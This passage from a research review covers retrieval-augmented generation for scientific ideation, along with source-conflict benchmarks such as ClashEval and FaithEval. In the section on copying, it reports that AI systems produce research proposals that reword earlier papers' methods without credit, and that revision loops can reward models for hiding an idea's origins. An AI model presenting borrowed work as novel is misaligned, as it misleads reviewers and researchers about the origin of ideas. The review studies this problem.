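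The formula for ordinary RAG also multiplies a retrieval term by a writing term for each passage, but it then adds the products, because any one good passage may be enough to answer the question. For a discovery that needs two inspirations, the products are multiplied together, because the system must find and use both. If it has a 50 per cent chance of finding each inspiration and a 50 per cent chance of using it properly, its chance of reaching the hypothesis is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent.

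Liu and colleagues argue that a system that did all three steps perfectly would solve discovery. Their argument assumes that most hypotheses come from a background plus a few existing pieces of knowledge, which they base on psychological research into creativity and on discussions with scientists. It also depends on identifying the right pieces. They used a language model to extract the question, inspirations and hypothesis from 1,386 papers published since 2024 in 12 disciplines. Five doctoral students checked 62 of these and found no major mistake in 92 per cent. But the students checked against the finished papers, whose introductions can make the origin of an idea look much tidier than it was.

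In the retrieval test, a model receives the titles and abstracts of about 75 papers, two or three of which are the real inspirations. The rest are decoys, drawn equally from closely related work, elsewhere in the discipline and other disciplines. GPT-4o did best of the 12 models, with 45.7 per cent of the real inspirations among its top three choices and 83.4 per cent among its top 15. Random choices would find 4 and 20 per cent. Size helped only up to a point. Llama-3.1 found 37.9 per cent in its top three with 8 billion parameters and 44.9 per cent with 70 billion.

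Liu and colleagues see these scores as a sign that models have absorbed connections that scientists have not noticed, but the models may be finding many of the real inspirations by matching subjects. Those inspirations all come from the papers' own reference lists, so many are probably on the same subject as the question. The models' mistakes fit this explanation. When GPT-4o chose its top three, it picked a given decoy from closely related work about 100 times as often as one from another discipline. In a sample of 100 retrieval errors by the models, 56 came from judging papers by overlap in the title or abstract, and another 23 came from missing useful papers in other disciplines that used different terms.

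Models also had difficulty once they had the right papers. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct inspirations, the best model's hypotheses earned 57 per cent of the available marks for covering the key points of the real hypothesis. In the ranking test, the smaller Llama model's choice changed on 92 per cent of pairs when the two hypotheses swapped places.

All 12 models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 searched the literature by core concept instead of wording, which let it find connections between disciplines that use different vocabularies. These are selected cases, but they show GPT-5 succeeding where the older models went wrong. Harder tests have also appeared. *Inspire* (2026) tests literature search for open research problems with models such as Claude Opus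 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Reconstruction* (2026) has models try to recover a paper's idea from its bibliography. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) draws on researchers' own accounts of how they made their discoveries, which should be a better record of inspiration than a reference list.

### Same topic or same principle

Searching by similarity works well for facts because a passage that answers a question nearly always shares its subject. A page that gives the date a bridge opened will mention the bridge. But if an engineer wants to make a bridge lighter without weakening it, a search for similar papers would return papers about bridges. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2026), in *TCA-SIR*, point out that a useful source might be about bone, which is light but hard to break because a hard shell surrounds a web-like interior. The engineer can borrow that structure and build it in steel.

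Shahhosseini and colleagues also argue that similarity search keeps a model close to clusters of work that people already know. They see more promise in knowledge graphs, where a system can follow links from one field into another. But reaching a distant field isn't enough by itself. SciMON's graph linked "knowledge acquisition" directly to "image matching" without indicating how image matching could help.

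Different people can also find different parts of the same source useful. Someone designing a self-repairing material would read the paper on bone to learn how fractures heal, and ignore the lattice. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani therefore argue that a single summary of each paper isn't enough, and that the system has to work out what is useful in a paper for the specific problem.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this on problems from ResearchBench. For each pair of problem and candidate paper, it writes brief reasoning, states the principle that might carry over, and scores the pair from 0 to 1. The same model generated the training examples before this training. It wrote explanations with the real inspirations identified, and graded how well each paper would transfer on a five-step scale. The results below are for 240 problems not used in training, with margins of error of about 3 to 5 percentage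 points.

| How Llama-3.1-8B chose the papers | Real inspirations in its top three |
|---|---|
| Untrained, stating each paper's principle without seeing the problem | 18.9% |
| Untrained, stating the principle with the problem in view | 21.9% |
| Untrained, choosing papers directly | 37.1% |
| Trained, giving only a score | 44.3% |
| Trained, stating the principle and then giving a score | 48.1% |

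The trained system did clearly better than direct choice and slightly exceeded GPT-4o's score on the full benchmark, though it was tested on fewer problems. But asking an untrained model for the principle made its choices much worse. Most of the gain came from training, and the model got a good part of it without writing any principle. Stating the principle added 3.8 points, which is less than the margin of error on either figure. So Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani have good evidence that a model can learn to recognize useful papers, but weaker evidence that it does so by thinking in principles.

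It is also unclear how often the system finds anything like the bone. In one of the main examples, the problem is how to improve the liquid-helium tank that cools an instrument on the XRISM satellite. The inspiration is a paper on the helium tank for a similar instrument on another satellite, ASTRO-H. An ordinary similarity search would probably have found that paper, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

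The written principle does not always reliably explain the score either. In some cases the model ranked a real inspiration highly but wrote that it doubted the paper would help. This resembles the problem of citation faithfulness, because the reason a model gives for a choice may not be what produced it.

The computation required is another obstacle. An ordinary vector search builds its index once and reuses it for every question. A system that reads each paper in light of the problem has to reread the papers for every new problem and write an explanation for every candidate. That is feasible for 75 papers but not for millions. A faster search could narrow the field first, but if it does so by topic, it may discard the paper on bone before the better method can assess it.

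### One system, both jobs

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses the literature both to generate ideas and to check them. A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, and several agents work on it. Each agent is a copy of Google's Gemini model with its own instructions and tools.

The Generation agent searches the web for papers, summarizes them and builds hypotheses on the summary. It can also rely less on documents, for example by simulating a debate between imaginary experts. The Reflection agent, acting as a peer reviewer, first rejects obviously poor hypotheses without searching, then searches the literature to judge whether the rest are correct and new. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and assesses each one separately, much as some evaluations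 split an answer into atomic claims. A hypothesis with a mistaken assumption can still be viable if the main idea doesn't depend on it, so the agent checks for this too. Other agents rank the remaining hypotheses in a tournament and improve the best ones, partly by searching for papers that fill gaps in the reasoning.

If the Reflection agent finds a paper that already states a hypothesis, that is evidence that the hypothesis is correct but not new. Gottweis and colleagues tested the agent's correctness and novelty checks on 200 ideas from recent biology papers. Because these ideas were already published, a good reviewer should rate them high for correctness and low for novelty. Without search, the agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 for novelty, because it mistook ideas it hadn't seen for unpublished ones. With search, the average fell to 2.38.

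In these tests, searching the literature helped the agent much more with recognizing old ideas than with confirming true ones. Search did raise the average mark for correctness from 7.4 to 8.46, but this is less impressive because the agent could find the papers that the ideas came from. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, search hardly improved the agent's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its score rose from 0.643 to 0.651, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

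One of the system's suggestions shows both uses together. Gottweis and colleagues asked for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia but nobody had yet tried against it. One proposal was KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. According to the system's own review, researchers had already explored this protein as a target in the disease, though not with this compound, and the review rated the idea as moderately novel. Searching the literature could not show whether KIRA6 would work, so the team tested it on cells. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a control line without leukaemia. Halving the growth of two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, far more than for the control. Neither of the two other drugs that experts picked from the same list had much effect.

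Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and finds few negative results, because scientists seldom publish them. It can therefore label an idea new when the earlier work is behind a paywall, or when another laboratory tried it, failed and never wrote it up. This makes retrieval better at showing that an idea is old, which takes only one paper, than at showing that it is new.

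## Does retrieved material make output more original or more alike?

Searching the literature can show that an idea is old, but whether reading it helps a model produce newer ideas is a separate question. "Original" can mean that an output differs from everything already published, or that a batch of outputs differ from one another. A model that gave every user the same new idea would be original only in the first sense.

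### Almost no effect on code

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected that methods for reducing hallucination would also reduce creativity, because an unusual association can be either a good idea or a mistake. They tested three such methods, including RAG, on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

They tested RAG on NeoCoder, a set of 199 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces, each with about 30 correct solutions by people. A model solves each problem under a growing list of up to five banned techniques. Another model then lists the techniques in each program, and the score for "divergent" creativity is

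D = average over all programs of |T \ H| / |T|

Here T is the set of techniques in the model's program, H is the set of techniques that appear in any human solution to the same problem, and T \ H is the set of techniques in T that are not in H. A program that uses five techniques, four of which appear in human solutions, scores 0.2.

For each problem, the system searched a collection of coding tutorials, software documentation, code repositories and worked solutions, and added the top three extracts to the prompt. The table shows how much each method changed a model's score from its baseline as the bans accumulated.

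| Model | RAG | Chain of Verification | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | up to +3% | — | −1% to −0.5% |
| Llama 8B | down to −5% | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% |
| Llama 1B | −3% to +1.5% | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% |
| Mistral 7B | −2.5% to +2.5% | −3% to +2% | mostly below zero, with one rise to +3% |
| Qwen-coder 7B | −0.5% to +1.5% | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 5 per cent would take a score from 0.20 to 0.19. The changes under RAG are small and go in both directions, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that RAG has minimal impact.

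That may be due more to the collection than to retrieval. Codeforces problems are presented through short stories, while the collection was mostly technical documentation, and the team suspects that the search often returned nothing useful. They did not measure how relevant the extracts were. The share of programs that worked and obeyed the bans hardly changed either, as we would expect if the extracts didn't help. They also left RAG out of their other test, a story-writing benchmark called CS4, because there is no obvious collection to search for that task.

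The score gives credit for an unusual technique whether or not the program works. It also compares each program only with human solutions, so it could not have detected copying from the extracts or a loss of variety among the model's programs.

The other two methods had clearer effects, in opposite directions. In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them and then revises the draft. This raised divergent creativity for most models, and on CS4 it increased the variety of phrases in the two smaller Llama models' stories by 5 to 8 per cent. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) chooses each token by comparing the predictions from the model's last layer and an earlier one, and favours tokens that became more likely between the two. It usually lowered the scores slightly, and by about 8 per cent for the smallest model on CS4. Banerjee and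 colleagues suggest that the questions lead a model to consider alternatives, whereas DoLa subtracts early layers that also contribute to creative output. Making a model more factual therefore doesn't have to make it less creative, although the changes were modest and the measures imperfect.

### Learning from unusual examples

A poor match between problem and documents can't explain much if the researchers choose the material themselves. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, did this with OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They could therefore check which phrases in its output had appeared in training. They define originality, O, as the share of short word sequences that had not, and have GPT-4o score the quality, Q, of each output. Novelty combines the two in a harmonic mean:

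novelty = 2 × O × Q / (O + Q)

The harmonic mean of originality and quality is low unless both are reasonably high. Near-gibberish with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores only 0.18.

The model was normally given five randomly chosen examples of a task before attempting it. In the experiment, the five came from the most novel tenth of a pool of 1,000. Novelty, measured on five-word sequences, rose from 0.258 to 0.308 for lines of poetry and from 0.434 to 0.464 for puzzles about using everyday objects in unusual ways. Both gains were statistically significant, and quality also rose slightly. For story endings, the novelty score was 0.477, and choosing examples this way changed it by no more than 0.003.

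What a model reads can make its output slightly more novel. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B scored 0.594 on the poetry task without any special examples. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades originality against quality, and that starting with a better model helps more.

This also differed from ordinary retrieval because the researchers picked examples for their novelty, whereas a search engine picks documents for their relevance. Nothing suggests the most relevant poem would also be inspiring. A system meant to inspire might work better if it ranked material partly by how unusual it is.

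Counting unfamiliar phrases also has a drawback, because a model could raise its originality score by putting an old idea in new words. *GENIE* (2026) tested several automatic measures on pairs of stories, some differing in one feature such as the plot and others only in wording. One of the measures, the Creativity Index, also relies on unfamiliar word sequences, and its score rose more when a story was only reworded (by 1.29 standard deviations) than when the plot changed (0.93).

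### Ideas from the same papers

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of whether retrieval makes ideas more varied. Ten models wrote 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. In one condition, the models received only the topic. In the others, they also received the titles and abstracts of eight recent papers, chosen by one of five search strategies. Each strategy supplied ten different sets of papers per topic, and each model wrote five ideas from each set.

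The researchers turned each idea into a vector and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs. In the main comparison, which used four models from 2025, ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9 per cent less diverse than ideas written from the topic alone. But when the researchers pooled ideas from all ten sets, the ideas from four of the five strategies were 10.2 to 18.1 per cent more diverse than those written without papers. The fifth strategy, which followed chains of citations from paper to paper, had the sets that most resembled one another, and its pooled ideas were about as diverse as those written without papers.

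Each set of papers seems to pull the model towards a different range of ideas. Someone who gives a model eight papers and asks for 50 ideas will probably get a narrower range than someone who gives it no papers, and a much narrower range than someone who changes the papers every five ideas.

To see where the pull came from, Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and recalculated the model's token probabilities for an idea it had already written. The influence of paper k on one part of the idea, such as its motivation or its method, is

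A(k) = average over the tokens in that part of JS(π, π without paper k)

where π is the model's probability distribution for the next token and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If removing a paper leaves the probabilities as they were, its influence is zero.

The researchers divided each idea into four parts and found the most influential paper for each part. In 79.3 per cent of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers were the most influential across all four parts, and in 39.5 per cent a single paper was. Two ideas from the same set of papers shared the most influential paper for a given part about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if each paper had an equal chance. Batches of ideas that drew on a wider range of papers tended to be more diverse, with a correlation of 0.70.

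Some of this comes from the order of the papers rather than their content. When the team shuffled the same eight papers, whichever came first still received between 21.7 and 34.5 per cent of the total influence, depending on the model. No other position received more than 16.4 per cent. Shuffling the papers between runs would be easy to try, but the researchers have not tested whether spreading the influence more widely would make ideas more varied.

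The benefit of pooling may already be disappearing. With the 2026 versions of the same four model families, ideas written without papers had become more diverse, while ideas written with papers had hardly changed. Retrieval had increased diversity by an average of 0.015 on the distance scale, but with the newer models it reduced diversity by the same amount. Its advantage in quality grew by about 0.25 points out of 10, mainly because the newer models scored worse without papers. A language model did the scoring, and its quality ratings agreed only weakly with those of three doctoral students (a correlation of 0.31 on 20 ideas). Retrieval made little difference to how novel individual ideas seemed.

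Retrieving papers can make a model's ideas more varied, but they may still be less varied than people's. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) compared the titles of human papers with those of proposals from a system that retrieves literature. Across 12 topics, the proposals' titles had on average 76 per cent of the spread of the human ones, even though the system had already discarded near-duplicates. Switching to another model may not add much variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that detailed briefs, keywords and prompting strategies could make a single idea more novel, but the ideas of different models stayed similar, with a heavy bias towards digital technology.

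### When a model retrieves its own answers

Retrieved material will broaden a model's output less if the model wrote that material. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with 1,019 questions. In a typical run, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages, then expanded one of those answers into an article. The researchers added the article to the sources and asked the question again, repeating the process for up to 30 rounds.

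Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6 per cent) ended in what the researchers call collapse. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22 to 89 per cent. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the best Twitch streamers, its first ten answers named different people, but after five rounds all ten named the same ones. Repeating the simulation produced a different final list each time, so the model wasn't converging on a correct answer. The video game *Half-Life* disappeared from another list, although every answer had mentioned it at the start.

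For questions like these, which ask for the best products, places or people, "collapse" means that all ten answers name the same things, even if the wording differs. Answers to more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, count as collapsed if the two answers in every pair the researchers sampled paraphrase each other.

A single article written by the model could be enough to cause collapse. In one version of the simulation, about 3 per cent of the "best of" questions had collapsed before the model saw any of its own writing, and 22.8 per cent had after one of its articles replaced an original source. The models cited their own articles 38.9 per cent of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4 per cent and human-written pages 7.4 per cent. Their own articles answered the question more directly, but a large gap in citation rates remained after Druck and Smith controlled for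 this and other aspects of quality. Druck and Smith can't tell whether the gap came from the articles' style or from content that matched the models' own answers. Matching content seems likely to explain a good part of it, since each article repeated the answer the same model had just given to the same question.

Both researchers work at Graphite, a marketing firm, and most of their questions are ones marketers care about. All the questions sought information, and none asked for fiction or research ideas. The simulations also added no new human writing between rounds, which makes collapse more likely than on the real web. The researchers classified 42.7 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 as AI-generated, but they couldn't tell how many repeated ChatGPT's own answers. They don't claim to have shown that collapse is already happening.

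There is little independent evidence. Druck and Smith cite a 2025 simulation by Tianyu Wang and colleagues in which several language models shared one retrieval database and grew more alike over time. This supports the general mechanism, but it concerns differences between models, not between one model's answers. AI research agents would be a good place to look for the effect. *AgentRxiv* (2025), for instance, describes a system in which agents build on one another's papers. Losing variety in their ideas would do more harm than losing it in a list of streamers.

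### Copying in new words

When a model retrieves material for inspiration, the most characteristic failure is copying the idea it was supposed to build on. Staying close to the source, which is desirable in factual work, looks like plagiarism here. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of model output, treats repetitive writing as the main failure in creative tasks, but models also repeat themselves without retrieval.

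Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of the documents, which were new proposals on topics in natural language processing, after retrieving papers on each topic. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had chosen to showcase. Four were proposals from a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, and ten were papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist.

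The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant a significant part mixed methods from two or three papers without credit. They gave 18 documents a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the source papers, who confirmed 12 of those cases, or 24 per cent of all the documents. Five of the 12 were among the 14 showpieces.

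One of these was a proposal for measuring how unsure a language model is, called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its method matched that of a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues piece by piece, but with new terms. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", for example, became a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in the original study had judged AI proposals like this one more novel than human ones. They were not searching for sources, and nobody noticed the resemblance.

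The 24 per cent figure may be too high, because the experts were told to assume plagiarism and may have seen it too readily. In four cases, researchers who wrote the source papers lowered the score by two points or more. The figure may also be too low, because experts with limited time will miss some sources and it leaves out six suspected cases that nobody confirmed. The experts did not search human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that AI copies more than doctoral students do. Gupta and Pruthi also did not trace which ideas came from the retrieved papers and which from the model's parametric memory.

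Neither team behind the showpieces seems to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is in *AgentRxiv*, which reports that three plagiarism detectors found no plagiarism in the abstracts of its best AI-written papers. This is weak reassurance, because Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise known papers as new proposals, and Turnitin, a widely used commercial detector, caught none of the 36 they submitted. *AgentRxiv* itself calls for larger studies like Gupta and Pruthi's.

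The main difficulty is finding the source. Given a disguised proposal and the paper it came from, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the copy about 89 per cent of the time. When they had to search for the paper first, GPT-4o's rate fell to 68.5 per cent and Claude's to 51.3 per cent. A search engine that looks for an idea's original wording can miss the same idea in different words.

Detection has since improved. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) introduces ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into separate claims and checks each one against earlier work. It caught 367 of 380 disguised copies, and the check in another system, CoI-Agent, caught 368. ClaimNov wrongly rejected only 1.5 per cent of 400 ideas that researchers later published, while CoI-Agent rejected 3.8 per cent. Older checks were far too strict. The one in ResearchAgent rejected 98.5 per cent of those ideas, and a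 check that rejects nearly everything will also catch most copies. The copies were made on purpose, and should be easier to catch than a blend of three papers. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found AI judges of novelty to be brittle and advises against using them in place of human peer review.

### Why the source goes uncredited

A source can go uncredited even if it isn't deliberately hidden. Retrieved papers shift the probabilities of the model's next tokens, but nothing in that process records which paper shifted which token. To recover the link, Wang and colleagues had to remove papers one by one and rescore the text, which requires access to the model's probabilities that someone using a chatbot doesn't have.

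Asking a model for references may not reveal which papers shaped its proposal, because it can attach a plausible reference to an idea just as it can to a fact. In a few trials by Gupta and Pruthi, models asked for references mostly cited a handful of well-known papers. Those papers may be appropriate to cite in a proposal on the subject without having shaped it.

Citations are usually judged by whether the source supports the statement, which doesn't work for sources of inspiration. A paper on the structure of bone may inspire a design for a lighter bridge, but it supports no claim about bridges, so a system that checks citations for support would remove the citation. Crediting inspiration needs a different kind of note, which records where an idea started without implying that the source supports it.

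Some systems also reward a model for hiding an idea's connection to earlier work. For example, a model can satisfy SciMON's revision loop by changing the terminology and keeping the method.

A useful credit line could still be short. If one or two papers dominate most ideas, as Wang and colleagues found, a system could name them and a person could read them before claiming the idea as new. Reading order complicates this, because the paper at the top of the list would get more than its share of the credit.

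### Judging ideas by later research

A good idea is valuable as well as original, and reviewers find value hard to judge in advance. One alternative is to wait and see what scientists do. In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a system in which AI agents read data and literature, propose biomedical hypotheses and revise them over many rounds. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the steps that had led to better hypotheses.

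To see whether the hypotheses anticipated later research, they collected 16,440 publications and, for each model, kept only those that appeared after a cutoff date. A hypothesis counted as a match if a later paper offered something concrete for developing or testing it, such as an experimental design, a measurement or a gap in the evidence. Of the trained model's 1,176 hypothesis versions, 74 (6.3 per cent) matched, compared with 5.4 per cent for DeepSeek, 2.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models and 2.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

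A match doesn't mean that the later paper confirmed the hypothesis or that its authors had seen it. Another language model judged the matches, and several of the 74 may be versions of the same idea.

The ranking is also doubtful. A hypothesis went to the judge only if it shared at least three significant words with a later paper. Of the trained model's hypotheses, 30.2 per cent passed this filter, compared with 11.5 per cent of Claude's. Among those that passed, the match rates were nearly equal, at 20.8 per cent for the trained model and 20.0 per cent for Claude. Claude's proposals were very long, and the software used only the beginning, which often consisted of notes on sources and revisions. When Zhong and colleagues searched by title instead, 95 of Claude's 131 proposals passed, up from 15.

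The cutoff dates also differ. Claude's was May 2026, while the researchers gave Qwen, the base of the trained model, a provisional cutoff of April 2025. The trained model therefore probably had about a year more of later research to match. The researchers say these dates don't establish what each model knew. If Qwen's training data ran past April 2025, or the agents found newer papers while searching, some of the "later" research may have been among the sources.

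Judging ideas by whether they match later work can also reward obvious ones, because someone will soon publish the next step that everyone can see. Over two rounds of training, the automatic score for overall quality rose from 4.86 to 5.39 out of 10, mostly because the hypotheses became easier to test, but the score for novelty fell from 4.87 to 4.58. The trained agents also spent more of their time refining existing hypotheses and much less starting new ones.

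As a stronger test, Zhong and colleagues suggest fixing the hypotheses in advance, showing them to researchers and tracking which ones they pursue. A more direct test is to carry the ideas out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experts turned both AI-generated and human ideas into finished projects for reviewers to assess, and the AI-generated ideas turned out considerably worse than they had seemed before they were carried out.

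## What models do when sources conflict with memory or lack the answer

In factual work, the retrieved text should decide the answer. It is usually hard to tell whether it did, because the text and the model's parametric memory tend to agree. If a passage dates a battle to 1815 and the model would have written 1815 anyway, the answer is the same whichever source it came from. Lewis and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping one year's Wikipedia for another's. Later researchers have planted errors in passages, or removed the answer from them, to see what the model does.

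### Planting an error

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested six models on nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news stories, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each model answered first without a document, which showed what it had in memory, and then with one. In many cases, the researchers had put a wrong answer in the document.

The researchers introduced errors that ranged from subtle to absurd. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, so a dose of 30 mg could become 24 mg or 300 mg. They moved years by up to a century. They changed the name Bob Green to "Rob Greene" in the mildest version, "Bilgorn Grevalle" in a stronger one, and "Blob Lawnface" in the most extreme.

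The table covers the cases in which only the model's own answer or only the document was right.

| Model | Own answer right: copied the document's error | Own answer right: kept it | Own answer wrong: took the right one from the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
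| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

In this study, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 abandoned correct answers for wrong documents more than 60 per cent of the time. People often cite that figure for models in general, but Claude Opus did so about half as often. Every model copied right documents more often than wrong ones, by 59 percentage points for Claude Opus and 21 for GPT-3.5, so none was copying blindly. The test contains far more errors than an ordinary search would return, so these rates do not represent daily use.

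Models copied an error from the document less often either when the error was further from the truth or when they had been more confident in the answer they gave without the document. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that earlier answer. For questions about dates, each extra 10 percentage points of confidence made the model about 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer. For news stories, the effect was only about 1 point.

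An earlier version of the study, *How faithful are RAG models?* (2024), also varied the instructions. One prompt told GPT-4 to stick strictly to the literal document, and another encouraged it to use its judgement. With the strict prompt, the model followed the document more at every level of confidence. With the looser one, it followed the document much less as its confidence rose. A developer can therefore change how closely the model follows a document by adding a sentence or two to the prompt, but the strict prompt will also make the model copy more of the document's errors.

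### Good grounding, bad fact

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, treat copying a false document as the right response, whereas ClashEval treats it as a mistake. They took about 1,000 school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of made-up evidence for a wrong answer to each. One question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the accompanying document claims that wood is magnetic and that early shipbuilders made use of this. The prompt restricts the model to the information provided, so the correct answer is scored as "wood is magnetic" rather than "wood is buoyant".

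GPT-4o answered 96.3 per cent of these questions correctly without a document. With the false documents, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for people who tried a sample. This is the opposite of its error in ClashEval, where it followed false documents too often.

A model that repeats a false claim from its source, such as that Madrid hosted the 2024 Olympics, is well grounded but factually wrong. No single rate of following documents is right for every job. A lawyer who asks what a contract says needs the figure in the contract, even if the drafter mistyped it. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug needs the true figure, and a model that detects a misplaced decimal point could prevent serious harm.

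Ming and colleagues also tested two situations in which the right response is less debatable. In one, covering about 2,400 cases, they removed the answer from the document and told the model to reply "unknown" if the document didn't contain it. For example, one question asked how people in Dallas travelled to work in 2009, but the document gave figures for 2015. The 18 models scored between 13.6 and 68.4 points lower than they did with the original documents. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, had the largest drop, from 75.8 per cent to 7.4 per cent.

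In another 1,500 cases two documents disagreed, for example about the name of the tiger in *Life of Pi*, and the model had to reply "conflict". The GPT-4 models averaged 89 per cent on this task and the Phi-3 models 6 per cent. However, telling models to look for conflicts lowered accuracy when the documents agreed, from 90 to 85 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o.

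Larger models were not reliably more faithful to the documents. Within a model family, size did help a model recognize that an answer was missing, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 beat the smaller version by about 10 points. But this advantage didn't hold across all the models and tasks. A larger model is better at reading a document, but it also has more knowledge that can conflict with the document, and a test with false documents penalizes it for using that knowledge.

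How researchers write the false passage affects the result at least as much as which model they test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two well-known results that seem to contradict each other. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, and models still answered from memory 47 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues had a language model write a fluent passage supporting the wrong answer, and models followed it 96 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. A passage with one name changed may still contain details that fit only the original name.

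In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie and colleagues found that when the evidence was mixed, models showed a strong bias towards the part that agreed with their memory. Real searches usually return several pages, so mixed evidence may be closer to ordinary use than a single false document. In ClashEval, adding four more documents on similar subjects made GPT-4o and Claude Opus copy the planted error less often, but also made them less accurate overall.

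### Newer models and plausible errors

All the models in ClashEval and FaithEval are now out of date. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, ran similar tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with 150 advanced questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept the 86 that could support a believable false document and that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that answered wrongly after reading the false document could therefore very probably have answered correctly without it.

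On these questions, and on those from an older conflict test, the models chose the document's wrong answer more often than not. They mostly resisted FaithEval's documents, whose claims contradict common knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own answers most often. *Three Regimes* cites a similar result from Sun and colleagues for GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on tasks that call for parametric memory fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when a highly plausible document contradicted it. Newer models seem to have become good at rejecting absurd claims, such as that wood is magnetic, but they still accept believable errors.

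Luo and colleagues were more interested in whether the model warns the reader. If a model adopts a document's claim but adds that it contradicts the usual view, the reader has a chance to check. Only about a third of the answers mentioned a conflict, though every prompt contained one. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. The most common failure was to follow the document without comment, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and still chose the wrong answer.

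Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering than in the explanation they gave with the answer. Chat products often hide this reasoning, so in some cases the reader would not have seen the warning.

A second experiment placed the same false claims in a social media post, an encyclopedia article or a scientific paper, and the user asked for help with a realistic task, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the risky tasks than the other models did. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim. But the models were not consistently more likely to mention a conflict when more was at stake.

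The document's plausibility mattered much more. The models nearly always mentioned the conflict when the document was among the least plausible, but did so only about a quarter of the time when it was among the most plausible. This is the opposite of what readers need, because they can spot an absurd claim without help but need a warning about a subtle one. The models themselves scored the documents for plausibility, so some of this pattern may be circular, because almost by definition a model won't challenge a document it finds convincing. An expert might rate some of those documents as obviously wrong.

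The models also had no instructions for handling conflicts. Luo and colleagues point out that a system prompt, which developers write to govern a product's behaviour, might narrow the gap.

### When the documents don't contain enough

A search can also return accurate documents that don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency to separate this problem from mistakes in using the documents. The retrieved context is sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that context.

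The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. The model may combine facts in this way, but it may not add a connection that the context lacks. For example, a passage establishing that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

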